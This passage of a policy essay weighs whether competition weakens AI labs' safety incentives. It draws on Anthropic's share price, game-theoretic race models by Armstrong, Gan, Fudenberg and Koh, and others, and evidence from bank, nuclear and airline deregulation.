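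Anthropic's ownership should weaken the pressure that Stein described. Its seven founders jointly control a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, so outside shareholders cannot remove them over a bad quarter. In the draft, Anthropic told investors that its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with their "short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. But if the company has to sell more shares to pay for computing power, the price at the time will still matter a great deal. thezvi puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand.

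### What the share price can show

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19 after an initial offering at $83. On November 30 they rose 15.9 percent to close at $106.45, the day the company announced it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The company's market value rose by about $190 billion to nearly $1.42 trillion, according to the German investor article *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026). The rise does not by itself show that investors reward caution.

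That day is a poor test. MSCI added the shares to its global indexes at the close, so funds that track those indexes had to buy them whatever the news was. Reuters had reported the date at least six days earlier, so other traders could buy in advance and sell to the funds. finanzen.ch's *Anthropic-Aktie gewinnt* (2026) reported that the shares were already up 7.83 percent during the day, but that rise could include early buying by those traders. Talk of strong November revenue and a forthcoming announcement about encryption could also have raised the price.

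NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* shows that part of the news was also old, because the October prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. Tech Trenches, a blog critical of Anthropic, accepts that index buying makes the rise hard to interpret but says that the market at least "did not read six weeks as a cost". That doesn't follow, because index buying could have hidden a fall that the delay would otherwise have caused. Another German article, *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), more cautiously says that outsiders cannot tell what drove the price.

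The level of the share price is more informative than its jump. The company's market value of $1.42 trillion was about 40 times its revenue for the year to September, which makes sense only if investors expected large profits many years later. So investors can evidently look far ahead when the news is good.

A valuation that high also gives shareholders a lot to lose. If an accident with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance would destroy the company, halving that chance is worth about $710 million a year to them, more than three times the cost of the $200 million programme. Shareholders who believed those odds should want the company to fund the programme. But it would be worth the same $710 million to them whether the accident cost the rest of the world $1 trillion or $50 trillion, so even a share price that fully reflected the company's own distant losses would not show how much everyone else could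 lose.

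## Work out what competition adds

Even a monopolist would spend too little on safety if most of the damage would fall on other people. Competition can make a company more or less careful, and economists have built formal models to work out which. Many of these models describe a race to build very powerful AI. They show which facts about a market determine the effect of competition, but not how real companies behave.

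### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest-scoring team builds the AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

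The danger depends on three numbers. There are *n* teams. Each team's skill is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and *m*, so when *m* is large, skill matters more than cutting corners. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds a rival's success. It is 0 if the team would be just as happy with that as with its own success, and 1 if it would find a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself, the chance of disaster is

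1 − *m*/(*en*)

whenever *m* is less than *en*, and zero otherwise.

The formula comes from weighing two effects of a small cut in safety. The cut raises a team's chance of winning, and winning matters more to a team with greater enmity toward its rivals. But the team would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases the cut only adds danger. Teams keep cutting until the two effects balance. With *m* at 1 and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance is zero with two teams but still 60 percent with five.

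If the two hostile teams learn their own skill levels, or each other's, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent. A team that knows it is weak takes more risk to make up for it, and a leader that sees a close rival cuts its own safety precautions to stay ahead. Adding teams usually raises the danger too. The one exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill level, because more teams then make it less likely that the winner is weak and reckless.

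### What a month of delay costs a lab

Those teams choose a safety level once, so the model doesn't show how much time a race saves or how much danger the saved time adds. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates both for three identical AI labs.

Gan follows the labs through a *takeoff period*, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab always gives 5 percent of its computing power to safety research and chooses how to split the rest between capability research and customers. Computing power doubles every six months, and research speeds up as the models that help with it improve.

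*Hazard* is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. In Gan's model it rises with the capability of the models in use and with the pace at which labs train stronger ones. It falls as safety knowledge builds up, and a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage by almost two thirds. A lab that slows down reaches each stage with more knowledge but also spends more months there. With Gan's numbers, the extra knowledge outweighs the extra time, so slowing down reduces the total danger.

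A catastrophe at any of the three labs wipes out the value of all of them. Without a catastrophe, every lab keeps a business, and one also wins a commercial prize worth three times as much as a single lab's business. Finishing earlier improves a lab's chance of winning the prize, from one in three if all the labs tie to 55 percent if it finishes a year before two equally fast rivals.

What would make a racing lab accept one more month of delay? Gan measures the benefit of the month by how much hazard would disappear if all three labs took it. A racing lab accepts only if that is at least

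*Nr* + *k*(*N* − 1)*p*

Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *k* is how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds against each rival, and *p* is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. (Gan writes *k* and *p* as κ and π.) With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, *k* of 7.5 percent and *p* of one half, the hurdle is 0.75 plus 7.5, or about 8.3 percent. Hazards add up over time, and a total of 12 percent over a year means about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe.

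Suppose a lab's stake is worth $1 trillion. A month's delay costs it $2.5 billion because everything arrives later and another $25 billion because its chance of winning the prize falls, for a total of 2.75 percent of its stake. If it delays alone, it removes only a third of the hazard that all three labs would remove by delaying together. So it won't delay for a month unless a month's delay by all three would cut the hazard by at least 8.25 percentage points.

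A *common rule* is a limit that binds every competitor at once. If all three labs delay together, nobody loses ground, each lab loses only the $2.5 billion, and the whole reduction in hazard counts. The hurdle drops to 0.25 percent a month, about one thirty-third of what it was. Gan calculated what each arrangement would do:

| Arrangement | Computing power used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
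|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

After 69 months of doubling every six months, a lab would have about 2,900 times as much computing power, so even a research share of 0.06 percent would be more than all the computing power it had at the start. The last row is closer to what a government might try. One extra year, spent well, lowers the chance of catastrophe by 28 percentage points, leaving it close to one in two.

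### Restraint by one lab, more safety research and open publication

If one lab slows down on its own, its rivals get most of the benefit and carry on. When one lab cuts its research to the common rule's 0.06 percent, the other two slow only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction that the common rule achieves. Milder restraint does about as badly by comparison:

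| Share of computing power left for capability research | One lab adopts it alone | All three labs adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% chance of catastrophe | 52% |
| 5% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 57% | 6% |

If the prize were smaller relative to the business that every lab keeps, rivals would speed up when one lab slowed down slightly. A voluntary pledge by all three labs would not last either, because each would gain by breaking it while the others kept to the slow pace.

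Requiring more safety research leads labs to speed up, which offsets part of the benefit. In Gan's model, when every lab's safety share rises from 5 to 25 percent, the labs increase capability research to fill the remaining 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, it would be 4 percent. Labs also speed up when safety research improves. If they learned a quarter more from each month of it, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63 percent at an unchanged speed, but because they speed up, it falls only to 66 percent. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that covers audits but not speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

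The labs in Gan's model cannot choose how much to spend on safety, though. They give no weight to income from customers, so if they could choose, they would move the computing power that serves customers into safety research. The model therefore explains why labs go too fast, but it is little help in judging whether competition makes them cut their safety budgets.

Open publication works surprisingly well in the model. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, all three would work from the same knowledge and none could get ahead, so speed would no longer win the prize. Each lab's extra research would bring everyone's arrival forward a little and raise everyone's danger a little, in the same proportion as if all the labs had sped up together. A lab weighing earlier arrival against greater danger would therefore choose the pace that is best for the group, and the labs would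 slow to the pace of the common rule.

In practice, publication would fall short of this, as Gan acknowledges. Labs can gain a temporary head start by publishing late, they can keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever is published. Gan's calculation also counts only the risk that people lose control of AI. It leaves out the risk that publication might help someone get a weapon.

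### How much the prize explains

Two forces push Gan's labs past the pace of the common rule. One is the contest for the prize. The other is an externality, because each lab ignores what its own speed could cost the other labs. To measure the forces, Gan removes them one at a time, and the result depends on which goes first:

| Share of the extra risk due to the prize | If racing carries a 75% risk | If racing carries a 25% risk |
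|---|---|---|
| Prize removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Externality removed first | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

In the 75 percent column, removing the prize lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, most of the way to the common rule's 6 percent. If each lab instead counts all the harm its speed could do to the other labs but still competes for the prize, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the prize as well lowers it to 6 percent. The order of these changes matters because the forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the harm will accept three times as much harm in return for any gain from speed, including a better chance of the prize.

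When racing carries a 25 percent risk, a month of delay reduces the risk by less, and a racing lab's hurdle is 1.7 percent instead of 8.3 percent. The externality then explains slightly more than half of the extra risk on average. People who think AI is extremely dangerous therefore have reason to concentrate on the prize, while those who think it is very dangerous, but less so, should care about both the prize and the externality.

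Gan's common rule maximizes the labs' joint value, so the externality in this calculation includes only the other labs' losses. The calculation leaves out the rest of humanity's stake in avoiding a catastrophe and what customers lose by waiting longer for better AI. The best pace for everyone could therefore be slower or faster than 69 months.

### The inputs are assumptions

Nobody has measured the numbers that go into Gan's model. The 18-month takeoff, the 75 percent risk and the choice of three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research, then chose the value of *k* that would make them do so. The 18 months and the 75 percent are therefore inputs, while the 69 months and the 6 percent are results that hold only if the model's assumptions do.

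Some of the assumptions matter less than others. If a full-speed takeoff lasted 36 months instead of 18, the common rule would stretch it to 84 months and cut the risk to 4 percent, which is much the same result. But if racing carried a risk below about 12 percent, the labs would race at least as fast as Gan assumes even without a prize, because delay would prevent too little harm to be worth the wait. In surveys, AI researchers give median risk estimates of 5 to 10 percent, though not for a full-speed takeoff. If the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, no value of *k* makes the labs settle on putting half their computing power into capability research, because the same danger is packed into fewer months and a lab avoids more of it by hurrying. With a 12-month takeoff and the original *k*, they put in 95 percent.

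The most important assumption is that more time for safety research makes AI safer. Gan estimated the value of a month of that research from the AI Futures Project's judgment that strict safety reviews would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. If researchers learned nothing in the extra time, a slower takeoff would only add months of danger, and neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down. Anyone who doubts that safety researchers could use the time well should reject the conclusion for that reason, not because of anything about competition.

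### When two companies slow down by themselves

In Gan's model, each lab picks one research share and keeps it for the whole takeoff, so it can't reward a rival's restraint or punish a rival's speed. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can change speed whenever they like, so they can restrain each other without government involvement.

In their model, safety advances at a steady rate, slower than the companies' top speed. A disaster is possible only when the more capable company is ahead of safety, and the risk may grow as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. A company's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. *Pacing* means advancing exactly as fast as safety does, and *racing* means going at top speed.

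An example shows how the companies decide. Suppose that a year of progress at top speed adds 16 percent to a company's profits, while a year of its rival's progress takes off 8 percent. Safety advances at half of top speed, and the hazard is the same however far the companies get beyond it. If both companies race, their profits grow by 8 percent a year, and if both pace, by 4 percent. The outcome depends on the hazard:

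- Below 4 percent a year, both companies race, because the extra growth is worth more to them than the danger costs.
- Between 4 and 8 percent, either outcome can last. Both companies would rather pace. But a company that slows down against a rival that never will gives up 8 points of growth to avoid a smaller hazard, and avoids it only until the rival catches up.
- Above 8 percent, pacing can last and constant racing cannot, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps going.

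In general, the limits are (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*. Here *g* is the speed of safety as a fraction of top speed, *α* is the gain from a company's own progress, and *β* is the loss from its rival's progress.

Competitors can restrain each other when they fear losses of their own, but an unlikely catastrophe may never worry them enough. In the example, a hazard of 1 in 1,000 a year is one-fortieth of the lower limit, so both companies would race even if a disaster would cost other people $1 trillion. Fudenberg and Koh count only the companies' lost profits, and note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also bore some of society's losses.

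Faster progress in safety, a higher hazard and more patient owners also favour pacing, though patience matters only when the hazard grows as companies get further ahead of safety. In the middle range, each company paces as long as the other does, because breaking away would lead both to race from then on. The outcome there depends on what each company expects of the other, so a convincing promise could move them from racing to pacing without changing anyone's profits.

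Secrecy weakens the threat because AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, so rivals learn about a burst of speed only later. If safety advances at half of top speed and the delay is six months, a company that cheats gains a lead worth three months of work at top speed before anyone can respond. When the hazard is between the lower and upper limits, pacing can survive only if the delay is short enough. Above the upper limit, pacing can survive any delay, and below the lower limit it fails even with no delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track internal models could shorten the delay.

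That conclusion seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that teams take more risks when they know more about each other. But their teams move only once, so a team can use what it knows only to judge how much risk it needs to take. It can't use that knowledge to catch cheating and respond. AI companies release models every few months and watch each other closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's version is closer to the real situation on this point. However, it assumes that safety advances at the same rate whatever the companies spend on it, so it can't show what happens when a company slows down but skimps on safety research.

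### More companies and more money

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. The prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. In the model, if the same total resources are spread over more companies, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

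Once the number of companies passes a certain point, they keep racing even though each expects a loss on average. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's school of public policy, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds the same result, which it calls the "suicide region", in a two-player model meant to fit the race between the United States and China. A company's decision to race is therefore poor evidence that its managers think the race is a good idea, and they may be sincere when they ask for rules that would slow everyone down, themselves included.

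Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer when there are few companies, because they spend enough of the extra resources on safety, but more dangerous when there are many. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the danger in a market with two or three companies and reduce it in a crowded one.

In Gan's model, each lab brings its own computing power, so adding a lab also adds resources. The hurdle for accepting a month of delay rises from 5.0 percent with two labs to 10.6 percent with four. In another version, each new lab adds its own danger instead of dividing a fixed amount. Individual labs in that version can slow down as rivals arrive, but total risk still rises with every lab added, up to the five Gan tried.

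The models disagree about how competitors respond when one company slows down. According to UChicago Harris, a company that credibly commits to going slowly should lead its competitors to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. In Gan's model, competitors slow down only partly, and with a smaller prize they might speed up. The answer depends on how much the companies value the prize compared with surviving without it, so no model can settle the question.

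### Release now or test first

A company can also race by releasing a product before it finishes testing it. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that have each developed a possibly unsafe AI product. Either can release now, or test for a period and release only if the test finds no fault. The first to release keeps the larger share of the market later. An unsafe product causes an accident, the seller pays for part of the damage, and the product comes off the market.

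Their formulas allow a worked example. Suppose there is a 55 percent chance that both products share a dangerous flaw, and that a year's testing would certainly find it. A safe product earns $1 billion a year, which the companies share if both are selling it. An accident costs them $1 billion between them, and a company that releases a year before its rival keeps 80 percent of the market. The table gives a company's expected profit over two years:

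| | Rival tests first | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests first | $225 million | $90 million |
| Company releases now | $260 million | $175 million |

Each company expects to earn more by releasing now, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release untested products and expect $175 million each, although they could have expected $225 million each if both had tested. If the first company to release kept only 60 percent of the market, both would test. At 70 percent, both might test or both might release, but each would release only because it expected the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out. Such races become more likely as the companies' products grow more alike, because if one product is safe, the other probably is too, and the larger share gained by releasing early is worth more when a rival is also in the market.

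Competition can also make companies too slow. If tests are poor and the products are similar, each company would like the other to release first and reveal whether the technology works, so fewer products come out early than would maximize the companies' joint profit. Choi and colleagues considered the case where an accident costs a company as much as a safe product earns in one period. They found that as the chance of a flaw rises, companies first race to the bottom, then wait for each other. When the chance of a flaw is above about 73 percent, no company releases early, with or without competition.

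Choi and colleagues assume that an unsafe product can do no further harm once it comes off the market, which suits a faulty chatbot or a self-driving car. But if a mistake kills everyone, nobody can learn from it, so in the worst cases competing firms have no reason to wait for a rival to find the danger first.

### When competition makes products safer

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about a different kind of danger. It considers a company that provides a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that each have a customer chatbot. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The agencies can pay for extra training that makes such accidents rarer.

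An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it sells more, partly by taking sales from its rivals. No agency cares about its rivals' lost sales, so competition leads them to spend more in total on safety than would be best for the industry's profits. In Gan's race, each lab also gains by taking business from the others, but it does so by being faster, which leads the labs to go too fast.

The provider of the language model may still spend too little on safety. Its safety work benefits all the agencies, but it recovers only part of that benefit through the fees it negotiates with them. Tsoy also found that a legal minimum for safety raises spending, though a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market.

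Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophes. The model covers frequent, minor errors that become steadily rarer as companies collect more training data, and assumes that the agencies bear the cost of their accidents. An accident that costs $1 trillion, happens once in a thousand years and falls mostly on strangers has none of these features.

Trout makes a similar distinction. Fierce competition should lead AI companies to prevent many kinds of accident, because safety work is hard to separate from work that makes the product better. But precautions against rare and very uncertain disasters bring no reliable advantage over competitors, so competition gives companies little reason to take them. A company may have greatly reduced everyday errors because its customers complained, so its record on those errors is weak evidence of how carefully it guards against catastrophes.

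### Four questions to ask about a market

*Is there a prize for being first?* The prize is anything the first company keeps after the others arrive. Choi and colleagues mention user data that improves the product, AI models that speed up work on the next model, and the difficulty customers have in switching. In Gan's model, halving the effect of a head start on the odds of winning lowers the chance of catastrophe with three racing labs from 75 to 49 percent.

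If a disaster at one company would also hit its rivals, each company ignores part of the harm it risks, and may even join a race that it expects will leave it worse off. If only the company that causes the disaster suffers, its rivals can gain from being careful, since they may have the market to themselves afterward.

*Can rivals see each other in time to respond?* Seeing released products is not enough if a company can work on something much stronger in secret for a year. Visibility also helps only companies that have some reason to hold back, so it will do little where the danger to their own profits is small.

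Where buyers notice safety before anything goes wrong, competition may produce more of it than a monopolist would. Otherwise, a company that spends more on safety raises its costs without gaining customers.

For labs racing to build powerful AI, the prize is probably large and the worst disasters would harm everyone. Rivals can study each other's released models but not their unreleased ones. Customers can notice a wrong answer but not a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. Of these conditions, what rivals can see is probably the easiest to change, because outside inspectors could report on new models before their release.

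## Compare industries under more and less competition

The best evidence on whether competition makes real companies careless comes from industries where competition changed while the work stayed about as dangerous. The United States came close to these conditions three times from the 1970s to the early 2000s, when governments removed rules that had sheltered banks, airlines and nuclear power stations from rivals but mostly kept the safety rules.

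A convincing study compares companies that faced new competition with similar companies that did not, over the same years. Comparing each industry before and after competition increased isn't enough, because other things changed too. Interest rates rose sharply while banks were losing their protection from competition, and flying had been getting safer for decades. The study also needs to measure a sign of danger that appears before a disaster does.

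### Banks with less to lose

When a US bank fails, its owners lose only what they invested, and government insurance repays most of its depositors. Insured depositors therefore have little reason to ask what the bank does with their money. For decades, risky banks also paid the same insurance rate as safe ones, so owners could take risks, keep the gains and leave the insurer with most of the losses. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, asked why this system worked well for most of fifty years and then ran into serious trouble in the early 1980s.

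Keeley's explanation was *charter value*, the future profits a company would lose if it failed. While the law kept rivals out, a bank's licence was valuable, and the owners did not want to lose it. As competition reduced those profits, Keeley argued, banks made riskier loans and held less capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses first.

Suppose a bank's owners have $40 million in it and can make some risky loans. The loans have a 90 percent chance of earning the owners an extra $10 million and a 10 percent chance of bankrupting the bank. The possible profit is worth $9 million on average. If the bank has no charter value, the possible failure costs the owners $4 million on average, so they make the loans. If the charter is worth $100 million, failure would cost them $140 million, or $14 million on average, so they refuse. The owners break even at a charter value of $50 million. Their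 decision doesn't depend on how much the insurer would lose.

In a working version of the paper, Keeley (1988) tested the idea on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. He measured charter value as the ratio of the market value of a company's assets to their value in its accounts, since investors pay more for a bank they expect to earn extra profits. This ratio fell sharply in the 1970s and had only partly recovered by the mid-1980s, according to *Sources of Bank Charter Value* (Furlong and Kwan, 2006). Keeley found that companies with higher ratios held more capital. They also paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, so the depositors with money at risk seem to have thought them safer.

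Interest rates also changed during this period, which complicates this explanation. Savings and loan associations, which specialized in mortgages, began to fail in large numbers in the 1980s. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *The Thrift Insurance Crisis* (1989) traces those failures to an unexpected jump in interest rates between 1979 and 1981, and estimates the resulting shortfall in their insurance fund at about $90 billion. Keeley studied a different kind of lender, but those lenders faced the same interest rates.

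Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, challenged the theory that competition makes banks take more risk. They called the evidence "mixed" and described a mechanism by which less competition increases risk. Banks with few rivals charge more for loans, and borrowers who owe more interest have less to lose by taking risks.

For example, a business borrows $1 million for a year. It can choose a project that is certain to earn $150,000, or one that has a 98 percent chance of earning $152,000 and a 2 percent chance of losing the $1 million, in which case the business closes and the bank bears the loss. At 4 percent interest, the safe project leaves the business $110,000 and the risky one leaves it $109,760 on average, so it chooses the safe one. At 8 percent, the figures are $70,000 and $70,560, so it chooses the risky one. A bank without rivals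 would still rather charge 8 percent, because it earns about $18,000 more per loan on average, even after defaults.

This is Keeley's argument applied to the borrowers instead of the bank. More competition leaves the bank with less to lose and its borrowers with more, and we can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger. Boyd, De Nicolò and Al Jalal (2006) wrote in *Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* that the evidence had not settled the matter either, partly because most studies had a good measure of risk or of competition, but not both.

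### What happened when states let in outside banks

For most of the twentieth century, US states kept out banks from other states. According to Jayaratne and Strahan, in *The Benefits of Branching Deregulation*, no state let an out-of-state company buy one of its banks in 1975, but by 1990 every state except Hawaii did. States admitted outside banks in different years and from different states. California, for instance, admitted banks from Arizona and five other states in 1987, and from Nevada in 1989.

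In *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?*, Jiang, Levine and Lin (2017) used this untidy process to measure how much new competition each company faced. Banks tend to expand into nearby places, so when California admitted Arizona's banks, a bank in southern California faced a greater threat of competition than one in the north. The researchers could therefore compare companies in the same state and year, which rules out a recession or policy change in that state as the explanation. The study covers 446 bank holding companies from 1987 to 1995.

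When a company's exposure to new competition rose from the 25th to the 75th percentile, its share price became about 48 percent more volatile, and the average loss on the stock's worst days rose by a similar proportion. Profits and charter values fell, as Keeley's theory predicts. The exposed companies also lent more to new customers, whom they presumably knew less well, and relied more on income from sources other than interest.

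This comparison is much better than Keeley's, but it measures the volatility of share prices rather than bank failures. Bisetti, Karolyi and Lewellen (2019), in *Deregulation, Market Structure, and the Demise of Old-School Banking*, measured deregulation differently and also found thinner profits and more risk-taking. But they found that the affected banks were more likely to be bought by other banks, and talk of a takeover can move a share price without making the bank less sound. The result also depends on how competition is measured. When Jiang and colleagues used cruder measures from earlier research, such as whether a state had admitted any outside banks, they found no significant effect. They take this to show that the cruder measures miss what matters, which is plausible, but a sceptic could see it as a reason to doubt the result.

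In contrast, Jayaratne and Strahan reported in 1998 that banks' loan losses fell after states let them open branches statewide, and fell by less after states admitted outside banks. They thought efficient banks had grown at the expense of inefficient ones. The contrasting findings could both be true if competition removed some bad lenders but left the survivors with thinner profits to protect them in a crisis.

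Competition does not always keep charter values low, either. Furlong and Kwan found that in mid-1990 more than half of the listed bank holding companies had negative charter values. By the end of 2003 nearly all had positive ones, although banks had been free to merge across state lines since 1997. Furlong and Kwan attribute much of the recovery to a strong economy and better-run banks.

Five years after those figures end, the United States was in its worst banking crisis since the 1930s, so a high charter value is not enough to keep banks careful. One reason may be that researchers estimate charter value from share prices, which Baron and Xiong found to be too high during lending booms. Another may be that fear of losing a valuable bank restrains only managers who can see the danger.

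The 2008 crisis also tested whether closer attention to shareholders would have helped. Beltratti and Stulz (2012), in *The Credit Crisis around the Globe*, compared the share returns of large banks in many countries from July 2007 to December 2008. Banks with more shareholder-friendly boards did significantly worse during the crisis and had been no less risky before it. According to an earlier version of the paper, large banks did better if they entered the crisis with more capital and more of their funding from deposits.

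Beltratti and Stulz did not find that banks with shareholder-friendly boards were safer, as they should have been if the main problem had been managers ignoring their owners' interests. Either the owners had little reason to object to risks that fell largely on other people, or they failed to see the risks. Giving owners more power would not have helped in either case. However, Beltratti and Stulz did not set out to explain the crisis, and they did not measure competition.

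### Reactors that moved into competitive markets

Most US nuclear reactors used to belong to local utilities, which sold electricity at prices that state officials set to cover the utilities' costs. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, as states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies, which had to sell power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would cut corners on safety.

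Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared reactors that were sold with those that stayed with utilities. She looked at fires, unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction, serious enforcement actions by the regulator and workers' radiation exposure. After the sales, safety at the sold reactors improved relative to the others. Her estimates are imprecise because such events are rare, but the result held across a range of checks. The sold reactors were also running more, which should have created more chances for something to go wrong. Davis and Wolfram had found that the sold reactors' output rose by 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year in total.

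Hausman's explanation is that a reactor costs little to run once built, so its owner loses a lot of money whenever it stops. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $30 per megawatt-hour above its running costs, a one-day shutdown costs $720,000 and a one-month shutdown costs nearly $22 million. Utilities whose prices followed their costs had less to lose from a shutdown. The independent owners therefore had a stronger reason to maintain equipment and train staff well, which seems to have made the reactors safer too.

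The argument depends on a regulator that will shut an unsafe reactor. Without one, the owner could keep a faulty reactor running, and the $720,000 a day would become a reason to put off repairs. Hausman (2014) warns in an article for the London School of Economics that her result might not hold if safety rules became looser. She adds that an owner who expects to close a plant soon may skip repairs, since there are few future profits to protect. Limited liability also remains a problem, because no reactor owner could pay for the worst accident.

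### Operators who inspected each other

The US nuclear industry also inspects its own reactors. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, the utilities that owned reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. INPO inspects each plant, usually about every two years, with teams that include staff from other companies' plants. It grades every plant and tells the chief executives how theirs compare, but it does not publish the grades.

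The political scientist Joseph Rees argued in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that INPO works because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them, which gives every operator a stake in how the others behave. Klein and Leffler saw such shared damage as a reason for each company to take less care. In Rees's account, it also gives companies a reason to watch each other, provided that somebody organizes the watching.

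Pressure from other operators had limits, though. In 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty in the control room. INPO had been criticizing the plant for years without much effect. After the shutdown, INPO took its criticism of the managers to the company's board, and the company's top executives left. Rees concluded that INPO's private pressure works largely because the government can impose harsher penalties.

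*Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) found that unplanned shutdowns became less common after Three Mile Island. Most of these shutdowns begin with an emergency stop, which puts extreme stress on equipment and makes a serious accident more likely. We can't attribute the whole decline to INPO, because the government tightened its own rules in the same years.

In 1979 INPO's members served separate territories, so a utility lost no customers by teaching another one how to run a safer plant. Even in a competitive market, reactor owners have little to hide from each other, because electricity is the same whoever generates it and one reactor's good safety record does not take sales from another. Companies that compete by offering a better product have more reason to keep what they know secret.

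### A monopoly that ignored a warning

The worst nuclear accident since Chernobyl happened at a company with very little competition. Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had a monopoly on supplying electricity to households in its region, at regulated prices based on its costs. Large customers had been able to switch suppliers for about a decade, but few had. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut outside power to TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi plant, a tsunami about 14 metres high then flooded the backup generators, and three reactors melted down.

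TEPCO had prepared the Fukushima Daiichi plant for waves of about 6 metres. In 2008 its staff estimated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres, and managers asked for further study instead of building defences. In 2012 a commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the 2011 accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

Competition did not force TEPCO to economize. The company could afford a sea wall, and its regulated prices might well have covered the cost. But it had too little reason to build one, as one would expect of a company that regulators rarely pressed and that could never have paid for the damage. The Japanese government later put the cost of the disaster at more than 20 trillion yen, and it had to take control of TEPCO to keep the company in business.

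Monopoly does not explain the accident either. The Onagawa plant was nearer the centre of the earthquake and belonged to another regional monopoly, Tohoku Electric. The tsunami there was about 13 metres high, but Tohoku had built the plant almost 15 metres above sea level, and its reactors shut down safely. The two companies faced the same kind of market and the same national regulator but had made different decisions decades earlier.

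The accident also shows a gap in Hausman's mechanism. Owners who want to avoid losing a day's output will fix pumps and train operators, but a sea wall doesn't prevent ordinary shutdowns. If TEPCO had sold all its power in a competitive market, its managers would have had the same weak incentive to build one.

### Airlines after 1978

Until 1978 a federal board decided which US airlines could fly each route and what they could charge. Congress then opened the industry to competition, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) continued to regulate safety. Many people expected flying to become more dangerous, or thought it had. McKenzie's *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate* quotes the lawyer Paul Stephen Dempsey, who wrote in 1990 that "intense price competition" had harmed safety.

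The accident figures did not support this. Rose (1991) found in *Fear of Flying?* that accidents per million flights fell by 54 percent between the ten years before the change and the ten years after, about as much as the trend from 1955 to 1977 would have predicted. Accidents that began with an equipment failure, which should have become more common if airlines had been neglecting maintenance, fell by 71 percent between the 1970s and the first half of the 1980s. The accident rate for 1987 to 1990 was slightly above the trend, but four years were too few to tell whether this was chance.

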